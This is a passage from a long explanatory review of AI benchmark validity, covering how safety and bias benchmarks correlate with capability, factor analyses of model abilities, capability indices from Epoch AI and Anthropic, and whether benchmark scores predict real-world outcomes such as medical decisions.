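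The eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study show a similar pattern. Five of them claim to test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet the analysis spread those five across three groups, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The groups also line up closely with scoring methods:

| Group | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
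| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller models built for scoring text |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

AdvBench and Health-ORSC might group together because both involve a particular kind of harm, or because a phrase search misses the same polite, unusual refusals in both. To find out, one could grade the same AdvBench answers by phrase search and by AI judge, then see which benchmarks each set of scores agrees with. Desai and colleagues ran a similar test by having a second AI judge regrade four benchmarks. All nine of their main results held, but both graders were language models, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of using an AI judge at all.

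### BBQ accuracy and the relabelling test

Several developers report BBQ accuracy as their evidence on bias, but the benchmark's label may be the most misleading in the study. In the item about Maria and John at the gym, a model could wrongly answer that John is the strong one for either of two reasons. It may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have missed that the passage doesn't show who is strong and picked a name because most questions have an answer.

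Suppose an unbiased model misreads 30% of the BBQ passages and picks one of the three options at random for each of those. A third of its guesses are right, so it scores 80%. A model that reads every passage correctly but wrongly picks the stereotyped person in 20% of the items also scores 80%. If further training eliminated the first model's misreading, its score would rise to 100% without any change in its bias. When models differ more in reading and reasoning than in bias, BBQ accuracy will mostly rank them by reading and reasoning.

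To test for this, Desai and colleagues calculated BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation with reasoning tests and subtracted its average absolute correlation with other bias tests. A positive difference means that "reasoning" describes BBQ accuracy better than "bias" does. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) overall, 0.12 for the older models and 0.18 for the newer ones.

This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy doesn't rank models the way other bias tests do. It is weaker evidence that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning, because bias tests agree so poorly with one another that almost any test of general skill could agree with BBQ more closely than they do. However, the idea that BBQ measures reasoning came from earlier research, in which BBQ had grouped with reasoning tests, and not from the same data used to test it.

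A second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, requires a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender and education, and penalizes different predictions for different groups. Desai and colleagues noticed that its scores correlated strongly with knowledge tests, then ran the relabelling test on the same scores, which gave 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). They suggest, plausibly, that the correlation is negative because a model that knows more about historical inequality may make more unequal predictions. But testing a pattern on the data that suggested it tends to confirm it, so this result needs to be confirmed on new models.

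OR-Bench's over-refusal scores, by contrast, fitted its own label, "over-refusal", better than "reasoning", "knowledge" or "comprehension", by 0.52 to 0.62. This shows that the method doesn't label every safety test a capability test. But the test was easy to pass. The other over-refusal benchmarks in the study have the same format as OR-Bench and used the same AI judge, and the researchers compared "over-refusal" only with capability labels, not with "refusal". "Refusal" would have been a much harder comparison, because refusal and over-refusal have a strong negative correlation and the method ignores the sign.

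### What a low correlation can mean

Weak agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is bad. Random noise in the scores also lowers a correlation, and psychologists have a standard correction for it. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that is not noise, or equivalently the correlation to expect between two interchangeable versions of the test. If two tests have reliabilities *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ, then

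corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(*r*ₓ × *r*ᵧ)

Suppose two bias tests correlate at 0.45 and have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.75. Correcting for unreliability means dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. This raises the correlation to 0.67, so agreement that looked modest is fairly strong after correction. The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated, which is doubtful if the same AI judge grades both. It also can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

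Noise from the choice of items probably explains little of the disagreement between safety tests. If models' true scores on a 1,000-item test average around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, this noise adds about 1.6 points of error, and the test's reliability is about 0.98. A true correlation of 0.50 between two such tests would be measured as about 0.49. But the study's version of MATH has only 30 items, so with the same spread of true scores, its reliability would be about 0.55.

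A concept may also have several parts that don't rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The total is useful even if the signs are only loosely related. They think safety is more likely than capability to have loosely related parts, because what counts as safe depends on the task, the user and the setting.

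HarmBench combines several kinds of refusal. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that place the request in a longer context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. On held-out results, the best statistical model with a single refusal ability gave the outcome that occurred an average probability of about 72%, while one with a separate ability for each kind of request gave it about 77% (geometric means, calculated from the reported log-loss). An AI model that declines to help with a cyberattack may still recite song lyrics, and the HarmBench total adds the two behaviours together. Two refusal tests could therefore disagree just because only one includes copyright.

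Stewart and colleagues had planned to study four datasets, but on three of them models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. Too little variation may sometimes also explain low agreement between refusal tests.

A third explanation is that two benchmarks define the same word differently. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds items in more than 20 collections of benchmarks that match a description of what someone wants a model to do. The researchers ranked eight models on a benchmark designed for that purpose and again on the matching items from elsewhere, using only cases where human reviewers had judged the items relevant. For questions about Hinduism, models at the top of a dedicated multiple-choice test fell almost to the bottom on passage-completion items. To allow for noise, the researchers checked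 how well small random samples of the dedicated benchmark reproduced the full benchmark's ranking.

They traced such reversals to three causes: a different scoring rule, a narrower or different idea of the skill, and a shift from recalling something to applying it. The label "solving puzzles", for instance, covered both counting the objects of certain colours to the right of a pencil and helping a beginner with a crossword. With only eight models, a few close scores can change a ranking a lot, so the examples of mismatched items are more convincing than the size of any one reversal. The examples also suggest that reading some of the items before trusting the label is a practical remedy.

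When two bias benchmarks disagree, one may be faulty, or both may be sound measures of different things. Low agreement doesn't show which is the case without a clear definition of what each test is supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues name the lack of such definitions as a limit on their results.

### What a high correlation can mean

High agreement is just as ambiguous, because two benchmarks can agree without measuring the same ability. Among children aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. In Desai and colleagues' study, the largest model with a published size has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so size alone could produce similar rankings on two otherwise unrelated tests.

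Training may strengthen the effect. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes that language models' shared training task, predicting the next piece of internet text, dominates their performance on very different benchmarks. If so, knowledge and reasoning could be distinct in principle but hard to separate in today's models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing labels, and suggest that later studies do so.

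Two years earlier, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. The paper combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into the single weighted total that captured the most variation between the models, 70.8%. It then correlated this total with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

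| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Overseeing AI on hard questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written attacks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
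| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

A total that captures 70.8% of the variation in 12 capability benchmarks typically has a correlation of about 0.84 with each of them. ETHICS and TruthfulQA, at 0.82 and 0.81, correlate with the total almost as strongly as ordinary capability tests do. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability or the amount of computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

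Besides ambiguous items like the one about the gym, BBQ has "disambiguated" items that supply the missing fact. If the passage added that Maria lifts twice as much as John, the right answer would be Maria. Scores on the disambiguated items correlated 0.77 with capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones correlated −0.37. BBQ's creators included the disambiguated items as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported the score on them as a safety result for its Gemma models. Desai and colleagues' BBQ accuracy score averages the two kinds of item, so part of its link with reasoning may come from items that weren't meant to measure bias on their own.

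Whether a calibration benchmark measures safety or capability can depend on its formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated 0.96 with accuracy across chat models because it also rewards being right, so comparing models by Brier score mostly means comparing their accuracy. Another measure, which counts only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

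A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may be less likely to repeat misconceptions, so TruthfulQA could measure truthfulness well and still add little to what MMLU shows. Ren and colleagues' results are more relevant to whether a score is evidence of safety work than to what the benchmark measures. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would have a low correlation too. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and include Llama 2 and Mixtral, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

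The newer study gives the general idea some support. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts. The average difference was only 0.04, a much weaker result than the correlations of 0.8 in the table.

### The case for releasing individual answers

Most of these checks require knowing which items each model got right, so researchers can't run them on the scores in a release announcement. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish these item-level results by default, along with the items, the test conditions and the models' responses. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

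One of the paper's examples is a set of simple deduction problems from the bAbI benchmark. A typical problem is to work out what Emily is afraid of from facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf". When the researchers grouped items by which models got them right, items with the same answer tended to fall together. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name, perhaps because wolves are commonly feared. A model that tends to answer "wolf" gets credit for deduction on every wolf item, and this can't be detected from the average score.

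Desai and colleagues looked at individual items in bAbI and found another problem, this one in how they had run the benchmark. Their prompt told models to reply with one word, but the correct answer to 52 of the items is a route of two steps, such as "west north". On those items, 47 models scored zero. The problem was one reason the team excluded bAbI.

One objection to publishing such data is that test items may end up in training data. The paper replies that evaluators could keep some items back, restrict access to approved researchers or release the data after a delay, and that open records would make contamination easier to detect. Many analyses also don't require the questions themselves. Checking whether scores reflect one ability or two, for example, requires only a grid of numbered items and models, with a 1 or a 0 in each cell. A developer could publish such a grid even for a private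 test of dangerous skills without revealing the questions. The grid wouldn't have exposed the bAbI problem, though, because finding that required looking at the answer key.

Another objection is the extra work. The paper says that most of the effort would probably go into converting and checking files, since evaluators already have the responses, but that somebody would also have to maintain a shared archive for years. Collecting the data again takes a lot of computing time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and they have released their results so that the creators of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing tests it agrees with.

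## What lies behind correlated scores

When scores on many tests correlate, they may share a cause. The standard way to look for one in psychology is to assume that an unobserved variable, called a latent factor, helps produce every score, and to estimate how strongly each test depends on it. Researchers who apply this method to AI benchmarks mostly agree that capability scores rise and fall together, but they disagree about why.

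### How factor analysis works

The simplest latent factor model is

score = loading × ability + error

If scores and abilities are on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the loading is the correlation between the test and the ability. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on that ability will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, provided their errors are unrelated. The ability accounts for 81% of the variance in the first test's scores and 64% in the second's. "Error" covers everything else, including random noise and anything peculiar to a single test, such as an awkward answer format.

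Analysts see only the scores, so they have to infer the loadings from the correlations. Suppose three benchmarks, A, B and C, correlate at 0.72 (A and B), 0.54 (A and C) and 0.48 (B and C). Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on a single ability reproduce all three correlations exactly. This is little evidence that the benchmarks measure a single ability, because an analyst can usually find three loadings to fit three correlations. Adding a fourth benchmark, D, makes the idea testable. If D has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate 0.45 with A, 0.40 with B and 0.30 with C. If it correlates 0.70 with C instead, C and D must share something that A and B lack, and the analyst needs another factor.

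The calculation produces a list of loadings but doesn't name the factors. A researcher names each factor by looking at which tests load heavily on it and deciding what they have in common, so a label like "reasoning" is that researcher's interpretation. If all of those tests are multiple choice, "skill at multiple choice" may fit the loadings just as well.

Even the number of broad abilities can depend on how the analyst presents the result. Suppose two reading tests load 0.8 on one factor, two arithmetic tests load 0.8 on another, and the factors are unrelated. An analyst can describe the same correlations with one broad factor on which all four tests load 0.57, and a second on which the reading tests load 0.57 and the arithmetic tests load −0.57. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so analysts need a reason beyond the correlations to choose between them. They call this choice rotation.

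### The first factor studies of language models

Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this method to language models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford. They analysed the scores of 29 models on tasks from HELM, the Stanford collection of evaluations. Their analysis was exploratory, meaning the data determined which tests went with which factor. They found three factors, which they named language modeling, reasoning and comprehension.

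The reasoning factor included the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, but also the bias benchmark BBQ. Years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracks scores on reasoning tests. The comprehension factor was more mixed, covering factual recall and summarization as well as bAbI, a benchmark that a cognitive scientist on the team had classified as deductive reasoning. It also correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, so it may partly have measured model size.

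The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of error where 0 is a perfect fit, was 0.26, and researchers conventionally accept values up to 0.10. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few language models. The study is therefore better evidence that scores on different tasks are correlated, at 0.56 on average, than that language models have three abilities.

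Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample and started from a theory. They took 591 language models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. They tried to sort the leaderboard's tests into abilities that psychologists recognize in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found no acceptable statistical model that kept those abilities separate. The statistical model that fit had a general factor, on which every test loaded heavily (0.81 on average), and a narrower factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge. They called the general factor "Artificial General Ability". It accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, and the size of the language models explained about a quarter of the variation in the factor.

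### Separating model size from ability

Kearns suspects that such broad factors mostly reflect model size. A plain factor model uses only scores, so the strongest pattern it finds may be the difference between large and small models. Human test takers have no comparable property that someone can increase to improve most of their scores at once.

Computer scientists account for size with scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its number of parameters or the computing power used to train it. As a first step in extending these laws, Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model, which they treated as capabilities. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that capture the most variation. The first combination captured about 80% of it.

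Kearns objects that principal component analysis has no error term. Suppose one benchmark's grading program rejects answers that end with a full stop, and some models always add one. A factor model can assign the lost points to that benchmark's error term. Principal component analysis treats them like any other variation, so they can distort the estimates of the models' capabilities. Those estimates may then predict scores less accurately on a new benchmark without the fault.

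His own "structured capabilities model" combines the two approaches:

1. Convert each score to log((score − chance)/(1 − score)), where "chance" is the score from blind guessing, and rescale it.
2. Let a model's size influence each of its abilities.
3. Let the abilities, plus an error specific to each test, produce the converted scores.
4. Estimate all of these relationships together.

The conversion is needed because scores cannot exceed 100%. On a test with four answer options per question, a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.77 to the converted score, while a rise from 62.5% to 67.5% adds 0.27. This fits the idea that a model has to improve more to gain five points near the top of the scale.

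Kearns fitted the model to 4,395 entries on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, using 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and judging whether an argument is logically valid. To separate the effects of his two changes, he fitted four versions, each with five factors. The third column below gives each large factor's share of the variance that all five factors explain together.

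| Version | Error of fit (RMSEA) | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain factor model | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Size added | 0.089 | Not given |
| Scores converted | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Size added and scores converted | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

One factor dominates in the plain model but disappears in the full model, and Kearns concludes that the general ability Ilić and Gignac describe is best explained as a proxy for scale. His results support this less strongly than he suggests, because the dominant factor also disappears when he converts the scores but leaves size out.

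Adding model size improved two standard measures of statistical fit that penalize complexity. This shows that size helps predict scores, as scaling laws had already made clear, but not that size alone accounts for the general factor. In the plain model, size explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor.

In the thesis, the average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64 before any adjustment for size, and 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. The variation along the largest single dimension of the data shrank by about 20%. Size therefore explains some, but not most, of the agreement between these tasks.

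The factors in the full model don't match the usual benchmark labels either. One covers counting, simple formulas and reading dates, and scores on it improve in fairly small models. Another covers sarcasm, judgements about causes and, to a moderate degree, logical deduction. The remaining large factor covers tasks with many steps, such as following shuffled objects, and mainly the largest models do well on it. A developer could reasonably label tasks from all three groups "reasoning".

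Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task he had left out. For each of the 19 tasks, he used the lowest 80% of scores to predict the highest 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for model size alone. His method did better than Ruan and colleagues' on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the two methods were equally good. About 70% of the difference in their average error comes from a single task, on sequences of events, and the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). The claim that the abilities Kearns estimated generalize better is therefore unproven. Both methods did far better than size alone, which is some evidence that scores contain information about ability beyond a model's size.

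The sample's 4,395 entries also contain less information than 4,395 independent entries would. They represent only 64 architectures, and Ilić and Gignac had discarded most of an earlier version of the same leaderboard as redundant. All the tasks are multiple choice, so a factor common to all of them could partly reflect the format.

### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Most models never take most benchmarks, which makes ordinary factor analysis difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid the problem by assuming from the start that each model has one overall capability. They place models and benchmarks on the same scale with this equation:

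score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

This is close to the item response model that Desai and colleagues used, but *C* is a model's overall capability and *D* is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, not of a single question. The S-shaped function *σ* turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Each benchmark also has a slope, *α*, which is how sharply its scores rise with capability. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%.

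The method can compare two models that have no test in common. If an old model took only benchmark A and a new one took only benchmark B, a third model that took both connects them, because its scores show how much harder B is than A. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded any model with three or fewer scores.

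On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Capability also predicts a model's "time horizon", a separate measure of how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone. Combining benchmarks probably cancels out some of the peculiarities of each one.

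This does not show that models have only one ability, because Ho and colleagues built that assumption into the equation. They acknowledge that it is false and adopted it to see how well a simple equation would fit the scores. The equation fit quite well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two dimensions captured most of the variation. One was close to overall capability, and he named the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A single score leaves out these differences, which would matter to a buyer choosing a coding model.

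The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. Splitting a benchmark into two equally hard halves would make it count twice in the calculation without adding any new questions. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so their measure of "capability" probably does too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version

Epoch AI uses this method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index, with more recent data and a different numerical scale. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in early November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

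Anthropic's system cards report the AECI, or Anthropic ECI, a version of Epoch AI's index that uses different data. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it combined results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, with results from hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own internal ones. Few models and tests link the two sets of results, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. Its September 2026 card gives Mythos 5.1 an AECI of 161.98, which is on a different scale from GPT-6 Astra's 169 on the public index.

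Differences between AECI scores also need care. Anthropic scores Claude Opus 5 at 160.73 and Mythos 5 at 159.46, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1, 158.20 to 169.00, includes both. Anthropic calculated the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals therefore reflect how much a score depends on which of these benchmarks Anthropic includes, but not how it would change with benchmarks of a different kind.

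Anthropic uses the index to check whether AI progress is speeding up, which bears on one of its safety thresholds. In April it compared the rate of improvement before and after three possible turning points. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the turning point. A combined index can reduce the influence of one bad benchmark, but it can't make up for a shortage of hard ones. Most of the benchmarks were easier than the level of Mythos Preview, so the model's position on the index was uncertain. Anthropic called the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and relied on interviews with its researchers to conclude that AI had not caused the acceleration. By September it thought the data fitted a single jump better than a lasting change of pace.

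### Do developers publicize the tests that flatter them?

If developers train for the tests they publicize, or report only their best results, models should look more capable on publicized benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this by estimating each model's capability separately from publicized and unpublicized benchmarks, using a shared benchmark to put both estimates on the same scale. They counted a benchmark as publicized if any of eight developers had ever reported a score on it. To keep difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine publicized and ten not.

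Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicized benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. To test whether this gap could be due to chance, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random many times and measured the gap each time. Random divisions often produced gaps about as large, with an average *p*-value of 0.22. The study found no statistically significant sign that developers had trained for the publicized tests or reported them selectively.

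This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could easily miss a real effect. The study has only nineteen benchmarks, and a gap of 0.12 units might be significant with more. If training for a test raised every model's score by a similar amount, the increase could appear in the equation as an easier benchmark, with no change in the models' estimated capabilities. The study also doesn't address the selection that matters most in a release announcement, where a company picks the rows in which its new model beats its rivals. It counts a benchmark as publicized for every model even if only one company ever reported it.

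Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the research and employs two of the paper's five authors. The code is public, so others can repeat the comparison with newer benchmarks.

### The dispute over a general factor

Ilić and Gignac see their broad factor as a counterpart of *g*, the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed for human intelligence in 1904. Later results give this view some support, since scores on very different tests still correlate in larger samples, and one number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. If a broad ability explains these results, a GPQA score is some evidence of a model's performance far beyond science, though it is no better as a measure of *reasoning* in particular.

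Sceptics can accept all these correlations and still doubt that a broad ability causes them. The unobserved variable in the factor model could just as well be the date an AI model was released. Suppose coding and translation are unrelated skills, but developers improve both every year, so that each correlates 0.8 with release date. The two skills will then correlate at 0.64, and factor analysis will produce a factor on which both load 0.8. Training data could have the same effect if developers who collect better text on one subject usually collect better text on others too.

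Model size is the best-supported alternative, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a general ability. A runner's fitness is real even though it depends on hours of training. Larger models may score higher because size gives them a broad ability, or because it gives them many separate skills at once. Kearns's results fit both accounts. The five factors in his model can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still lie behind them.

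The choice of tests could also create a general factor. A collection of short, written, automatically graded questions may partly measure skill with that kind of question. Campbell and Fiske had the same doubt about their mechanical and electrical tests. Ho and colleagues refitted their model on 100 random selections of their benchmarks and found a similar rate of progress each time. But every selection came from the same collection, so the check can't rule out a bias shared by all the benchmarks.

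Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers would need many models of similar size, released within a few months of one another by developers who don't share data or base models. If these models' scores on different kinds of test still correlated strongly, neither size nor date could be the main cause. Kearns adjusted for size but not for release date. Researchers would also need to check whether the correlation depends on the choice of tests. They would have to define a wide range of tasks in advance, draw two random samples from it in several formats, and see whether a factor from one sample predicts scores in the other.

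Shared training is harder to rule out by observation, because nearly every language model learns from internet text, so an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take identical copies of one model, train one copy further on mathematics and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, and then test both on law, medicine and planning. If the mathematics copy improved on all of these, at least some of what it gained must be general. If it improved only at mathematics, it would seem more likely that scores in these subjects usually correlate because developers improve them all together.

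Kearns suggests altering the parts of a model's network that seem to support a particular capability and measuring how its scores change. If disabling the parts used for arithmetic also lowered scores on sarcasm and causal judgement, these tasks would have to rely on some of the same parts. Researchers would still have to check that they had not simply damaged the model's ability to read the questions.

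## Whether scores predict performance outside the test

Benchmark scores can agree closely with one another and still be a poor guide to how well a model works in a hospital or a software company. To establish criterion validity, researchers need an outcome from outside the test that matters to someone, such as whether a software project accepts a model's code. They measure it independently, so that one grader's quirks can't affect both the score and the outcome. Then they work out how much the score helps predict that outcome beyond what people already knew.

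It is easy to forget to check how much a benchmark's scores add to simpler predictors, such as a model's release date. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.70 with the quality of models' work, and so explain 49% of its variation. If release dates alone explain 50%, and dates and scores together explain 55%, the scores add only five percentage points to what a buyer could predict from the dates.

The range of models in the study matters too. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it is even, the correlation within a narrower group of models is

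narrow correlation = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among all models, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by the standard deviation among all models. If *r* is 0.80 and *u* is 0.25 for the leading models, the correlation among them is 0.32. The share of variation explained drops from 64% to 10%, although neither the benchmark nor the work has changed.

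Buyers usually choose among models with similar scores. In October 2026 the five leading models scored between 166 and 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, scored 157. A study that includes years of weaker models can report a high correlation between scores and performance outside the test that does little to help a buyer choose among those five.

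### Do economic benchmarks add anything?

Developers increasingly report "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. These scores are useful to a buyer who already knows a model's overall ranking only if they add information beyond it. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether they do, using the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis had published as of 6 July 2026. Four of the 12 benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of tool-using agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

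Zhu treated the benchmarks as items in one long test and the models as the people taking it. The leaderboard had 421 entries with enough scores to use, each a model at one effort setting. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the hypotheses that failed.

Zhu first tested whether economic benchmarks form a separate factor, as they should if they measure an ability of their own. Zhu calculated how much of the variation in the 12 benchmarks each possible factor captured, counting each benchmark's variation as one unit, and kept a factor only if it captured more than the corresponding factor did in 95% of random datasets. The first factor captured 9.53 units, above its threshold of 1.79. The second captured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first.

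Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on the leading factor, so Zhu removed the part of every benchmark's scores that release date predicted and reran the analysis. In a version with three factors, the leading factor's share of the variation explained by all three fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set, but its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data give little indication of how much of the factor is a time trend. Even after the adjustment, the rule for how many factors to keep left only one, with no separate economic ability.

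When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one of them. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, loaded more heavily on that factor (0.69) than two of the four economic benchmarks did, so "economic" isn't an obvious name for it.

In a second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from other information, for models not used to fit the equation. Release timing and model size explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores. The average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors from those 11 explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1.

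Both results can be true. A new factor has to capture a lot of variation that several benchmarks share, but a prediction can improve if the equation just gives more weight to the few benchmarks most like the hidden one. Terminal-Bench v2.1 probably has more in common with Terminal-Bench Hard than with a physics test, but a plain average weights the latter two equally. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. The gain is therefore evidence that a single number leaves out useful information, but not that economic work requires a separate ability.

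Zhu considers 96 entries a small sample for the structural test but adequate for the predictive test. The sample is small for the adjustment for release date, which has a very wide interval, but its size is a less convincing explanation for the missing second factor in the unadjusted scores. Even with many more models, the threshold from random data would only fall towards 1, and a factor that captured 0.91 units would still be below it. The predictive test needs fewer models because it compares two predictions for the same model, which cancels much of the noise. With only 24 entries and the same average gain, though, its interval would be about twice as wide and would barely exclude zero.

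The predictive result also depends on the method. It held for two linear methods and reversed for two that use decision trees. The linear methods predicted better overall, which is a fair reason to prefer them, but Zhu's plan hadn't specified which to use. Another limitation is that every outcome came from the leaderboard. The same company had run the hidden benchmark with the same software as the others.

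### Exam questions and hospital records

Medical benchmarks can be checked against hospital records of what doctors decided about real patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) used such records to check MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. It also found that 60 of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on exam-style benchmarks, of which MedQA was the most common.

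The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, the researchers searched the records of a large academic medical center for ten doctors' notes that mentioned that answer in the assessment and plan section, then tested models on those cases. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others if every question had the same number of cases.

| Model | MedQA | All hospital cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
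|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Llama 3 did best on the hospital cases and second worst on the MedQA exam. Alaa and colleagues describe the relation between the two scores as modest. Across these seven models, the correlation is about −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to 0.72. The interval is this wide because there are so few models, so the study can't show whether MedQA ranks models correctly for hospital work.

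MedQA looks more informative about a single model's strengths. On average, models were right in 45% of the cases matched to questions they had answered correctly and in 23% of the cases matched to questions they had missed. Part of that gap may exist because common conditions are easier both in exams and in practice. Alaa and colleagues saw little improvement when they compared a model's accuracy on cases matched to its correct answers with its accuracy on all cases, but "all cases" includes the matched ones, which hides part of the difference.

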